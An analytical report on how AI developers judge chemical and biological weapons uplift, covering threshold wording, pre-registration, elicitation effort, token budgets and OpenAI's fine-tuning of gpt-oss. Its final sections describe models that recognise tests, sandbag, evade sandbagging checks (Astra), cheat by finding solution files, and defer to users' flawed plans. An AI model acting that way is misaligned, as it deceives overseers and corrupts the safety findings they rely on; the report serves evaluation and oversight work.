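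A single verdict on "weapons uplift" would be meaningless. Mythos 5 scored well above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is considerable evidence about whether it can help a novice with known pathogens but very little evidence about whether it can invent a new one. Vague wording causes the same problem. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the model's uplift to people who could not otherwise build such weapons as "limited", a word with no cut-off.

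Thresholds with similar names can also differ between companies. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses CB1 and CB2 for two outcomes, the spread of medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill and the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people, respectively. A model could be below Meta's CB2 and above Anthropic's, or the reverse.

The evidence for CB-1 is indirect. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that Mythos 5 passes this threshold. It treats the model as having passed because it is generally stronger than earlier models for which the company could not rule CB-1 out, and the company would want compelling evidence before deciding otherwise. Anthropic first reasoned this way in its precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The latest flagship to which it applies this reasoning is Claude Opus 5.5, released in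 September 2026. In its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) says Opus 5.5 is broadly as capable as models that it had already "conservatively treated" as reaching CB-1.

The company had to weigh conflicting evidence about whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold. The strongest sign that it had came from a crop-disease exercise like the one for Mythos 5.1. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with a language-model specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, two of them world leaders in their subjects, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Several red-teamers also said the model had supplied work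 they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

However, reviewers rarely saw an idea they considered new. The model tended to go along with whatever plan the user proposed, even when it had noticed a flaw. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to construct attack scenarios, and when reviewers tested the plans, they found critical gaps in every one. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive results from short tests, because AI systems usually do worse in real work. It concluded that Mythos 5 was near the threshold but had not crossed it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

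Anthropic presumes that a model has crossed CB-1 when it is unsure, but when it was unsure about CB-2, it found that Mythos 5 had not crossed. The evidence was too weak to show whether the model had crossed either threshold, so the outcomes depended as much on these defaults as on the tests. Anthropic reduced the potential harm from a wrong verdict by blocking frontier biology research for general users, and it planned to give vetted users access through a separate programme. It also warned that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for instance by stealing it.

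The card does not say what result would have reversed the CB-2 verdict. Two generalist teams out of three were not enough, but readers cannot tell whether three would have been, or how many new ideas the reviewers would have had to see. Anthropic is more specific about its threshold for models that could automate AI research. It reports that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a set of engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and that it would expect a model able to replace its research staff to reach 85%. Readers can check that verdict against a number and see if a later model gets close.

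The CB-2 verdict on Opus 5.5 depends on the same kind of evidence as the one on Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 had similar test results to Mythos 5.1, and red-teamers found that it had not improved on the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users outside the field did not notice. Anthropic does not say in its summary what result would have put the model over the threshold.

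Readers can use the weaknesses that Anthropic published in June as a rough criterion for later models by checking whether each new card still reports them. This only helps if the list stays the same. Poor strategic judgement is one of the stated reasons for the verdicts on both Mythos models, but the summary for Opus 5.5 doesn't mention it by name.

Anthropic has since released two smaller models, the newer in October 2026. The table lists its CB-2 verdicts since June on five models. Anthropic treats all five as reaching CB-1.

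| Model | Release | Main reason for finding that it does not reach CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Few new ideas and poor strategic judgement, according to experts who worked with it |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | The same weaknesses, and poor technical calibration |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | No improvement on the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests |
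| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Well below stronger models that do not reach CB-2 themselves |

The verdicts on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 rest on comparisons with stronger models. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran only automated tests of chemical and biological ability, without human experts or participants. This is reasonable if a model that is weaker overall is also weaker at everything that matters for weapons. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA task, but this exception looks minor because it struggled to turn its predictions into designs. A mistake in assessing Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.1 would still carry over to the models judged against them.

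*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but objects that the verdict depends too much on subjective evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It also points out that Anthropic seems to have added no new automated test for CB-2 since late May.

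Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 shortly before it reached these verdicts. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks company policy changes, the earlier definition focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists through the whole process. Anthropic describes this as a clarification and disclosed it in its card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May. About two weeks later, it wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. A reader using the older definition might well have concluded that Mythos 5 crossed the threshold. The clarification may have had nothing to do with Mythos 5, but outsiders have no dated record of Anthropic's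 reasoning to confirm this.

### What a fivefold uplift means

A developer can also state a threshold as a multiple, but this is less precise than it looks. In its 2025 weapons-acquisition trial with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the fivefold threshold that Ho and Berg questioned. According to the Future of Life Institute, the participants were contractors from SepalAI and Mercor, and Deloitte graded the plans. The system card reported uplift of about 2.5-fold over the internet-only group's score of 25%, which implies an average score of about 63% with Opus 4.

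If scores cannot exceed 100%, which Ho and Berg could not confirm, the largest possible multiple is 100 divided by the baseline, or four in this case. Even a model that wrote perfect plans for everyone would then have stayed below the threshold. Anthropic did not treat the 2.5-fold result as reassuring, but an outsider can learn little from the multiple without the baseline.

| Internet-only baseline | Score at 2.5-fold uplift | Score at fivefold uplift | Gain at fivefold uplift | Largest multiple possible |
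|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 5% | 4 points | 100-fold |
| 20% | 50% | 100% | 80 points | Fivefold |
| 25% | 62.5% | Impossible | Not applicable | Fourfold |

If the percentages were chances of success, a fivefold uplift from 1% would add 40 successes per 1,000 attempts, taking the total from 10 to 50. The same uplift from 20% would add 800, taking the total from 200 to 1,000. A low baseline can also make a weak model look alarming, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold too.

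The percentages in Anthropic's trial were rubric scores, which need not correspond to chances of success. A plan can earn most of the points and still fail because it omits one essential step. Anthropic seems to have recognized this, because it also counted critical failures. The plans written with Claude had substantially fewer of them.

A multiple also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the rubric gave 20 of its 100 marks for things any literate adult could write. If the graders subtracted these marks from everyone, the internet-only group would fall from 25 to 5 and the Opus 4 group from about 62.5 to 42.5. The uplift would then be 8.5-fold, well above the threshold, although the plans had not changed and the gain would still be 37.5 marks. The uplift condition in STREAM's hypothetical decision rule is a gain of 30 percentage points, which the Opus 4 result would have met but the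 rise from 1% to 5% would not.

Neither measure is right for every purpose. If very few attackers succeed now, a fivefold increase in successful attackers could matter enormously even though it raises the success rate by only a few percentage points. A developer that uses a multiple should therefore publish both groups' scores, the limits of the scale and the reason for choosing that multiple. Ho and Berg could not work out where the fivefold figure came from. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and said that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

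### Registering a plan before the results

Pre-registration makes it much harder to adjust a threshold to suit the result. Before a study starts, the researchers file a dated plan with someone they don't control. The plan states what they will test and on whom, which result matters most, how they will analyse it and what conclusion each possible result would support. Economists and psychologists do this through public registries, such as the American Economic Association's registry and AsPredicted. Medical researchers have separate guidelines for what a trial plan should contain and for its statistical analysis, such as how to handle missing data. McCaslin and colleagues recommend these resources to people who run human uplift trials, because the field has no standards of its own.

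A weapons test can follow the same procedure without making the plan public. Under STREAM, a developer can either state its plan publicly or share it with a credible third party. On 15 December in STREAM's invented example, the developer sends its decision rule to the British and American government institutes that test AI models. It finishes testing by 23 December, its staff discuss the results for two weeks in January, and it releases the model on 25 January. The public card then gives the rule and the date the institutes received it, so anyone who doubts the verdict can ask them to confirm both.

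New information can make a registered plan look unsound. STREAM lets the developer interpret the results differently from the plan as long as it discloses the change. Readers can then compare the original plan, the change and the explanation.

Two changes in the Mythos 5 card show how such declarations might look. Anthropic disclosed that it had added two measures to the RNA task because it judged that the usual ones no longer separated its best models well. It kept its thresholds on the original measures and set none for the new ones. It also corrected its earlier scores for Opus 4.8, because the model's tool-calling errors had slightly affected them. Neither change altered a verdict. Anthropic did not describe a registered plan for either test, so readers have to compare old cards with new ones to see what else might have changed.

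To be useful, a pre-registered plan has to be in place before the developer tests the first version of a model. Anthropic, for example, tests several versions during training and considers the trend across them in its final decision. The company may therefore have a good idea of the finished model's score before testing it, so a plan registered the day before the final test would commit it to very little.

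A registered plan can prevent arguments over results like those in OpenAI's January 2024 study of GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biology PhDs with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. OpenAI reported that the gains were not statistically significant.

That conclusion depended partly on a correction for multiple comparisons. The study scored participants on five measures at five stages of an attack and analyzed experts and students separately, which allows up to 50 comparisons. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. If GPT-4 made no difference and the 50 comparisons were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would look significant. The common remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons,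 which for 50 comparisons gives a threshold of 0.1% for each.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons was too strict. The standard method works best when the comparisons are independent, but a person who gives an accurate answer is likely to give a complete one too. When measures overlap, the correction requires more evidence than it should, so a real effect is easier to miss. OpenAI had a good reason to make a correction and Marcus's objection was also reasonable, but by then both sides could see which choice would favour which conclusion.

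A registered plan would have settled most of this in advance, though it would not have given the study more participants. If OpenAI had registered, for example, the experts' overall accuracy as the main result, it could have tested that one result at the ordinary 5% level and treated the others as exploratory. It could also have chosen a correction suited to overlapping measures before anyone knew its effect. Most usefully, it could have said how large a gain would be worrying, a question on which OpenAI called for more research. Without an answer, even a clearly significant gain of 0.88 points would not have shown whether GPT-4 was dangerous.

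### Judgement and fixed rules

According to *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

There is a serious argument against relying on fixed numerical thresholds alone. Mythos 5 passed marks on both of its automated tests for novel weapons. A rule based only on those tests might have put the model over CB-2, even though experts were finding critical gaps in every attack plan made with it. Tests also go out of date quickly, so a cut-off that made sense for one model may mean little for the next. Much of the best evidence, such as a specialist's opinion on whether an idea is new, is not numerical.

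But the same freedom lets a company reach whichever verdict it prefers. If a model passes a test, the company can decide that the test was too easy, and if experts are impressed, it can emphasise their criticisms. Anthropic's reasons for discounting the results of Mythos 5 are individually plausible, but readers cannot tell whether it would have found equally plausible reasons if the results had been worse.

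STREAM requires a developer to say what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion and whether it registered that view beforehand. It does not require a mechanical rule, so the indicative, revisable set of results that Reed and colleagues suggested would be enough.

Such criteria can include expert judgement. Before testing Mythos 5, Anthropic could have written that it would presume the model had crossed CB-2 if most red-teamers saw an idea that was both new and workable, or if the generalist teams beat the specialists overall. The second condition would have been met, since Anthropic says the generalists did better overall. The company could still have concluded, for the reasons it gave, that the model was below the threshold, but it would have had to argue against its own criterion, and readers could have judged that argument.

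A company may be reluctant to pre-register a criterion, because if it later overrides that criterion, it looks worse than a competitor that never registered one. This gives every company a reason to stay vague. STREAM is voluntary and can do little about this.

### No added risk compared with other models

A developer can avoid the question of an absolute threshold by claiming that its model adds no risk beyond what already exists. Meta compared Code World Model, a coding model it released with open weights, with three open models from 2025: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. On chemical and biological tests of knowledge and experimental design, Code World Model consistently performed as well as or worse than the other three. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe from chemical or biological weapons.

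The report supports this claim better than most. It names the comparison models and their settings, and warns that its tests do not cover everything an attacker might need. It also discloses that gpt-oss-120b refused 3–4% of the questions on two private tests, which would have lowered that model's score and made Code World Model look stronger by comparison. The comparison models were not new when Meta dated the report in May 2026, so they probably set a stricter standard than the best open models of that month would have.

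The reasoning is also sensible up to a point, since a worse biology assistant should make little difference to an attacker who can already download a better one. But Meta's tests measured scores, and a model can also widen access by being easier to run. Code World Model has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, while Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion. A smaller model generally needs less expensive hardware, so more people could run it. Meta also did not retrain the model for harmful purposes, as an attacker with the weights could, because it assumed that attackers would not be experts in developing language models.

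A bigger problem is that the point of comparison keeps rising, which McCaslin and colleagues call a "ratcheting" effect. Suppose developers regard a gain of two points over the best available model as too small to matter. After 15 releases, each two points better than the last, the best model would be 30 points higher, and every developer could have said truthfully that its own model added almost nothing. A model can also add nothing over its predecessor and still score far above experts. In Anthropic's virology results, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 0.57, so the newer model added nothing on this test, but both scored about two and a half times the expert average.

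Anthropic's verdict on Haiku 5.5 also relies on comparison, but it is easier to interpret because Haiku 5.5 is weaker than models that Anthropic had separately measured against a stated threshold, CB-2. Meta's comparison is with models currently on the market, whether or not anyone has found them safe. For example, Meta published no biological results when it released Llama 4 Maverick.

STREAM asks developers who compare their model with a stronger one to justify the choice and describe its main uncertainties. If developers compare each new model only with those already released, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Code World Model, for example, is now one of the open models with which another developer can compare its own. A developer could limit this effect by keeping one reference fixed, such as the score of human experts or of a named model on a stated date, and reporting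 the distance from it in every model card.

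## Elicitation: model version, budget, scaffolds and fine-tuning

A fixed reference helps only if testers work equally hard to elicit the abilities of every model they compare with it. Scores depend on this effort as well as on the model, so two teams can report very different scores for the same model. A developer that bases a no-uplift finding on a low score therefore has to describe the effort behind that score.

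### Why a score is a lower bound

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because more effort can turn a failure into a success but cannot undo a sound success. The simplest example is allowing more attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. One attempt will usually fail, but five give a 67% chance of at least one success, because the chance of five failures in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With *k* attempts and a chance *p* on each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Testers call the share of tasks solved within *k* attempts pass@k. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, pass rates of this kind are the main statistics that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports from its pre-release tests.

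The length of each attempt matters too. Most tests stop a model once it has used a set number of tokens, the short chunks of text that it reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates that a task a person could finish in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to about 14 hours.

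AISI also found that newer models gained more from the larger limit than older ones did. This weakens the common claim that a new model adds nothing beyond its predecessor. If a developer tests both models with the same token limit, the scores may understate the new model's ability more than the old one's, and may look alike for that reason alone.

### How much effort changes a score

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them AISI researchers, measured the effect of token budget outside cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than testers usually allow.

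| Test | Usual token limit | Raised to | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
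| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the averages are rough. The averages also depend on the starting point. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests because it measures from 1 million tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues measure from the top of the usual range.

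Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five tests, by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the model whether its answer was correct sometimes helped too. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

None of these tests concerned weapons. According to AISI, the results differ because extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and least where feedback is weak or absent. If so, a larger token limit should help little on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, since the model cannot run the experiment. It could help much more on the newer tests of sequence design, where software can score each attempt. Those are the tests that bear on novel weapons, so token limits probably matter most for findings about the higher thresholds.

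A little direct evidence supports the first half of this. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers had several copies of a model answer a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and took the most popular answer to each question. Adding more copies did not raise the score.

### What a developer has to state

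Readers need the details in the table to judge whether a low score reflects low ability. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, asks for nearly all of them, though it requires a description of the fine-tuning data but not of the computing power used for fine-tuning. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three 2025 cards they graded described elicitation properly.

| Element | What the developer should state | How its absence can mislead |
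|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which version the testers used, whether it is the released one, and the estimated difference in ability | Readers take a draft's score for the finished model's |
| Safeguards | Which were on, how many questions the model refused, and how long testers spent on getting past refusals | A refusal looks like ignorance |
| Prompts | How testers wrote and revised them, with examples where this is safe | A clumsy prompt looks like a weak model |
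| Tools and scaffold | Web search, databases, software and memory, and how the testers chose them | A model without a search tool looks weaker than the product people will use |
| Attempts | The number per question, and how the testers chose the answer that counted | Readers cannot compare the score with a human's or another model's |
| Limits | Tokens, time and reasoning effort for each answer | A model that ran out of time looks unable |
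| Staff effort | Hours worked, and by people with what skills | Readers cannot tell a day's work from two months' |
| Fine-tuning | The source and size of the data, and the computing power used | "We fine-tuned the model" could mean almost anything |
| Variations | The score with each element changed in turn | Readers cannot see whether more effort would have helped |

The first row matters because versions with the same name can differ a lot. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. The results for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model also come from two versions. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final one, while OpenAI's model card covers the released one. Wallace and colleagues disclose this and warn that the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable.

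Removing a model's safeguards may not reveal its full ability. McCaslin and colleagues point out that on two chemical and biological tests in the system card for OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without. The training that stops a model from refusing can also damage its skills. A developer should therefore test both versions and base its finding on the higher score.

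Staff hours are a crude measure, because one experienced tester may achieve more in a week than a newcomer does in a month, but no other row shows how much work went into the test. In STREAM's invented example of good reporting, six researchers worked full time for eight weeks (roughly 1,900 hours), and outside specialists added 120 hours on prompting. A developer that had spent 20 hours in total could describe its methods in the same words, and without the hours readers could not tell the two tests apart.

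### A worked example

McCaslin and colleagues use invented results for an imaginary model to show how a developer could report variations.

| Conditions | Average score | 95% confidence interval | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: up to 8,000 tokens and 45 seconds, average of five runs | 47.3% | 42.1–52.5% | 68.8% |
| More scaffolding, same limits, average of five runs | 52.6% | 47.9–57.3% | 71.2% |
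| More scaffolding, longer limits, best of five attempts | 63.7% | 58.9–68.5% | 81.9% |

Under a 60% cut-off, based on undergraduates' scores in another invented example, the verdict depends on how the model is tested. Under standard conditions the model scores 47.3% and the whole interval lies below 60%, so the developer can rule the ability out. More scaffolding narrows the gap to the cut-off but doesn't close it. With longer limits and five attempts, the model scores 63.7% and the developer can no longer rule the ability out, though the interval still includes 60%. A developer that stopped testing before this last step could publish a negative finding that contained no false statements.

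Even in the first row, the last column gives reason to doubt the average of 47.3%, because the model's best run under standard conditions scored 68.8%.

The table's third row differs from the second in both its limits and its number of attempts, so readers cannot tell which change produced the extra 11.1 points. This matters because a real attacker can easily buy longer limits but cannot pick the best of five answers without knowing what a good answer looks like. A fourth row with longer limits and the average of five runs would have separated the two effects.

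The cut-off must also match the scoring method. The undergraduates' test was multiple choice. If each question had five options, and testers gave credit whenever any of five independent attempts was right, a model that guessed at random would score about 67% and pass the cut-off. A best-of-five score can therefore only be compared with a cut-off that the developer set for best-of-five scoring. Testers can instead make the model choose its own final answer, which is closer to what an attacker would get. McFadyen and colleagues tried something similar when they counted a model's first or last answer instead of its best one, and its success rate fell on most of their benchmarks.

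### What government institutes advise

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes the institute's own practice. Researchers start from a suitable baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will run, and try the experiment on a small scale first. They use separate tasks for tuning and for the final result. They look for serious failures in the set-up and fix them, and they record both what worked and what didn't so that colleagues don't repeat failed approaches. AISI acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft and that methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

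AISI also matches its elicitation effort to the attacker. Attackers range from lone novices to state laboratories, and they differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A finding about novices therefore needs at least as much elicitation as a novice could do or buy, including any scaffold or modified model that someone more skilled has put online. A finding about well-resourced teams needs far more. Only human trials can measure how well novices actually use a model.

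The other main guidance is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU and Japan, and used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Best Practice* builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft by the US standards agency NIST that was open for comment until the end of March 2026.

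The network's most specific advice is to split a test's questions into three groups. Testers use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% to refine their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only once, for the result they report. The network calls the failure to separate these groups one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also wants testers to log every change, why they made it and how it affected the score. They should report the model's reasoning effort, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. Testers should also record which company's servers ran the model, because a provider may limit how much text the model can handle or compress the model in ways that weaken it.

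Both documents are voluntary, and the network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. The guidance leaves out human trials, tests of AI agents on long tasks, and the interpretation of results, so a developer could follow all of it without learning what score would justify a finding of no uplift.

### Showing that elicitation has levelled off

A developer can show that several kinds of extra effort had stopped improving a model's performance, but it cannot prove that the model could do no better.

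The first requirement is that the improvement holds on tasks the testers had not used for tuning. In one procedure, which METR described in March 2024, testers improve their methods on a development set. METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures, such as those caused by a faulty set-up, from real ones. Testers may patch spurious failures even during the final test, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the task as a success, but they must leave real failures as they are.

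Weapons tests are often too small to split this way. OpenAI's set of protocol questions has 108 items, so a 30% share would be about 32. On 32 questions, the margin of error for a model that answers half correctly is about 17 points either way, which is wider than the gap between Astra's score and OpenAI's threshold. The network accepts that its percentages are only a rule of thumb. A developer with a small test could reasonably tune on all the questions and say so, because tuning on the reported questions tends to inflate the score, and that is the safer error for a no-uplift finding. But the developer could not use the same score to claim that a new safeguard or training method had improved the model.

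The second requirement is a curve of score against effort. In METR (2026), an analysis of how to measure model ability, a raw score is adequate if the curve is flat and the tester has spent a reasonable amount. If extra spending still brings high returns, the measure has to include the spending. McFadyen and colleagues give a working definition of flat. They take the gain between half the token limit and the full limit, and divide it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, to express it as points per tenfold increase in tokens:

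*g* = [score at the limit − score at half the limit] ÷ 0.30

They call remaining growth weak if *g* is below 1. If a model scores 50.0% with 5 million tokens and 50.2% with 10 million, *g* is about 0.7 and the curve has levelled off. If the second score were 51.0%, *g* would be about 3.3, and the developer should raise the limit and test again.

This definition requires precise scores. A *g* of 1 is a gain of 0.3 points when the limit doubles, but one question on a 108-question test is worth 0.9 points. A developer would have to average many runs before it could call the curve on such a test flat. AISI is working on a simpler idea, the "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computing no longer lets a model complete new tasks.

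A flat curve can also mislead, since the model may have hit a time limit or its scaffold may handle long tasks badly. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 levelled off when it received no feedback, but it was still improving at the largest budget tested when testers told it whether each answer was right. A plateau shows only that one kind of effort has stopped helping, so a developer should show curves for more than one kind.

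The most convincing check would be for a second team to start from the same model and work under the same limits, without seeing the first team's prompts. If the second team scores higher, the first had not elicited the model's best performance. If the scores agree, readers can be more confident, though two teams that rely on the same published methods may miss the same things. Disagreement would not be surprising, since Ghosh and colleagues found that outside and developer scores often differed by more than 5%.

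### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of elicitation by fine-tuning. When it released two open-weight models in August 2025, it acknowledged in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that outsiders could modify them, and that a rigorous assessment should include the changes a malicious party could feasibly make. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make the larger model as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks.

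The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of roughly seven figures in US dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. One kind of further training produced a version of the model that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Another aimed to improve the model's biology skills, using a web browser and a mixture of public, in-house and synthetic question sets. Some of the synthetic data targeted debugging laboratory protocols, where the model had trailed experts most in early experiments.

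On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. Experts scored about 20%, and the fine-tuned model beat them. A model card that reported only the released model's score would have been accurate, but readers could not have learned from it what someone could do with the downloaded weights.

Fine-tuning did not help everywhere. The model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on tacit knowledge but lower on the other biology tests that OpenAI ran itself. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with web access. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no other method the team tried added more than four points. Wallace and colleagues published these failed attempts,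 so readers can judge how hard the team tried.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests inside the company, concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold. That conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had placed just below High without explaining why. If OpenAI underestimated o3's capability, it probably underestimated that of gpt-oss too.

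Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that they did not try to restore the biology material OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. They also acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the rival open models. They therefore probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added, which is the more cautious error.

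METR, an outside group, reviewed the study's methods and results and made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group (*gpt-oss methodology review*, 2025). OpenAI asked only for suggestions that its staff could carry out within 14 business days using data they could obtain. The review is therefore better evidence that the study had no obvious gaps that could be fixed quickly than that a patient attacker could do no better.

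### Why open weights need a forecast

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards, test the model again or withdraw it, but it can do none of this to copies that people have already downloaded. Others may fine-tune the model and build better scaffolds, and AISI notes that falling prices let more people use larger token budgets. In October 2024, AISI suggested that a more sophisticated approach would test models at intervals throughout their lifetimes, but for open weights a bad result at a later test would come too late to act on.

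STREAM includes an item on how a model may improve soon. For open weights, this forecast matters as much as the score on release day. A developer can build one from its own tests with different token budgets and scaffolds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 50% against a threshold of 60%, and that the score rises by four points for every tenfold increase in tokens. If the price of tokens fell tenfold within a year, an attacker with the same money would reach 54%. A scaffold as helpful as the one in STREAM's example, which added 5.3 points, would bring the score to about 59%. This estimate is crude, since gains may overlap and curves may flatten, but it shows that a comfortable margin could disappear within the model's useful life. AISI also sees elicitation experiments as a possible low-cost way to forecast future abilities.

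The forecast matters less if attackers will soon have a better model. AISI reported in July 2026 that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller lag than it had measured through most of 2025. If open models in biology follow a similar path, an attacker in 2027 would have little reason to improve a 2025 model. But relying on this argument risks the ratchet that McCaslin and colleagues describe. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach the High or Critical level in this way, and they thought it possible that even small open models would reach High if progress continued at its 2025 pace.

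### Models that notice a test or hold back

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A model may behave differently if its instructions suggest that it is being tested, for example through an artificial scenario or a familiar question format. The network advises testers to report any case where the model remarks on being tested, and to discuss how this may have affected the results. It adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet know how to measure unspoken awareness. A developer's report that it saw no sign of test awareness is therefore weak evidence unless the developer explains how it checked.

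A useful account would give the number of transcripts examined by people or software, the share in which the model mentioned being tested, and the difference in scores between those runs and the others. The network recommends that testers who use software to scan transcripts compare a sample of its verdicts with human readers' judgments. A developer could also rewrite some questions to remove the obvious cues and report whether the scores changed.

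Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, threatens a negative finding more directly, because the model itself would be causing the low score. A sudden drop in a score is one warning sign, but it may have an ordinary cause. Anthropic, for example, attributed Mythos 5's drop on a virology task to shorter answers. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

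Fine-tuning offers a stronger check. Testers train the model on correct answers to some of the questions and test it on the rest. If a small amount of training produces a very large jump, the model probably had the ability already. If the score hardly moves, that is some evidence that the ability is absent, but it is not conclusive. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats "more boring failures" as a greater concern than models that resist training on purpose. Training a model to imitate human answers might hold it back if it works best with methods unlike any a human would use, or the testers might have too few examples for the training to work.

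Developers can also test their sandbagging checks by telling a model to underperform and counting how often the checks catch it. OpenAI did this with Astra, which was able to escape detection. A card should give the detection rate beside any statement that the model did its best, because a reader who knows only that the developer "checked for sandbagging" cannot tell whether the check catches nine deliberate failures in ten or only two.

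Testers also have to look for scores inflated by cheating, because an inflated score is not a lower bound on the model's capability. AISI says it found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. The network's examples include models that search online for a benchmark's answers or find solution files left in the test environment. Cheating raises the score, so it rarely produces a false finding of no uplift. It can do so if a developer compares its new model with an older one whose score was inflated.

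### What disclosure costs

Developers have good reason to withhold elicitation details. Competitors could copy prompts, scaffolds and training data that took months to develop, and attackers could use them to get more out of a model. Most of the fields in the table carry little of either risk. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of refusals, the version tested, the hours worked or the size of the training set.

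Whether to publish the results for each variation is harder to judge, because they are among the most informative figures for a reader but also show an attacker which kind of effort is most effective. A developer can reduce the problem by naming broad categories, such as "scaffold" or "longer limits", and publishing the gains without the methods. Wallace and colleagues did roughly this. They described their approach in general terms, did not release the fine-tuned models, and judged that the benefit of openness about the process outweighed the small amount of help it might give. Where even a category would reveal too much, STREAM lets a developer share the detail with an independent body.

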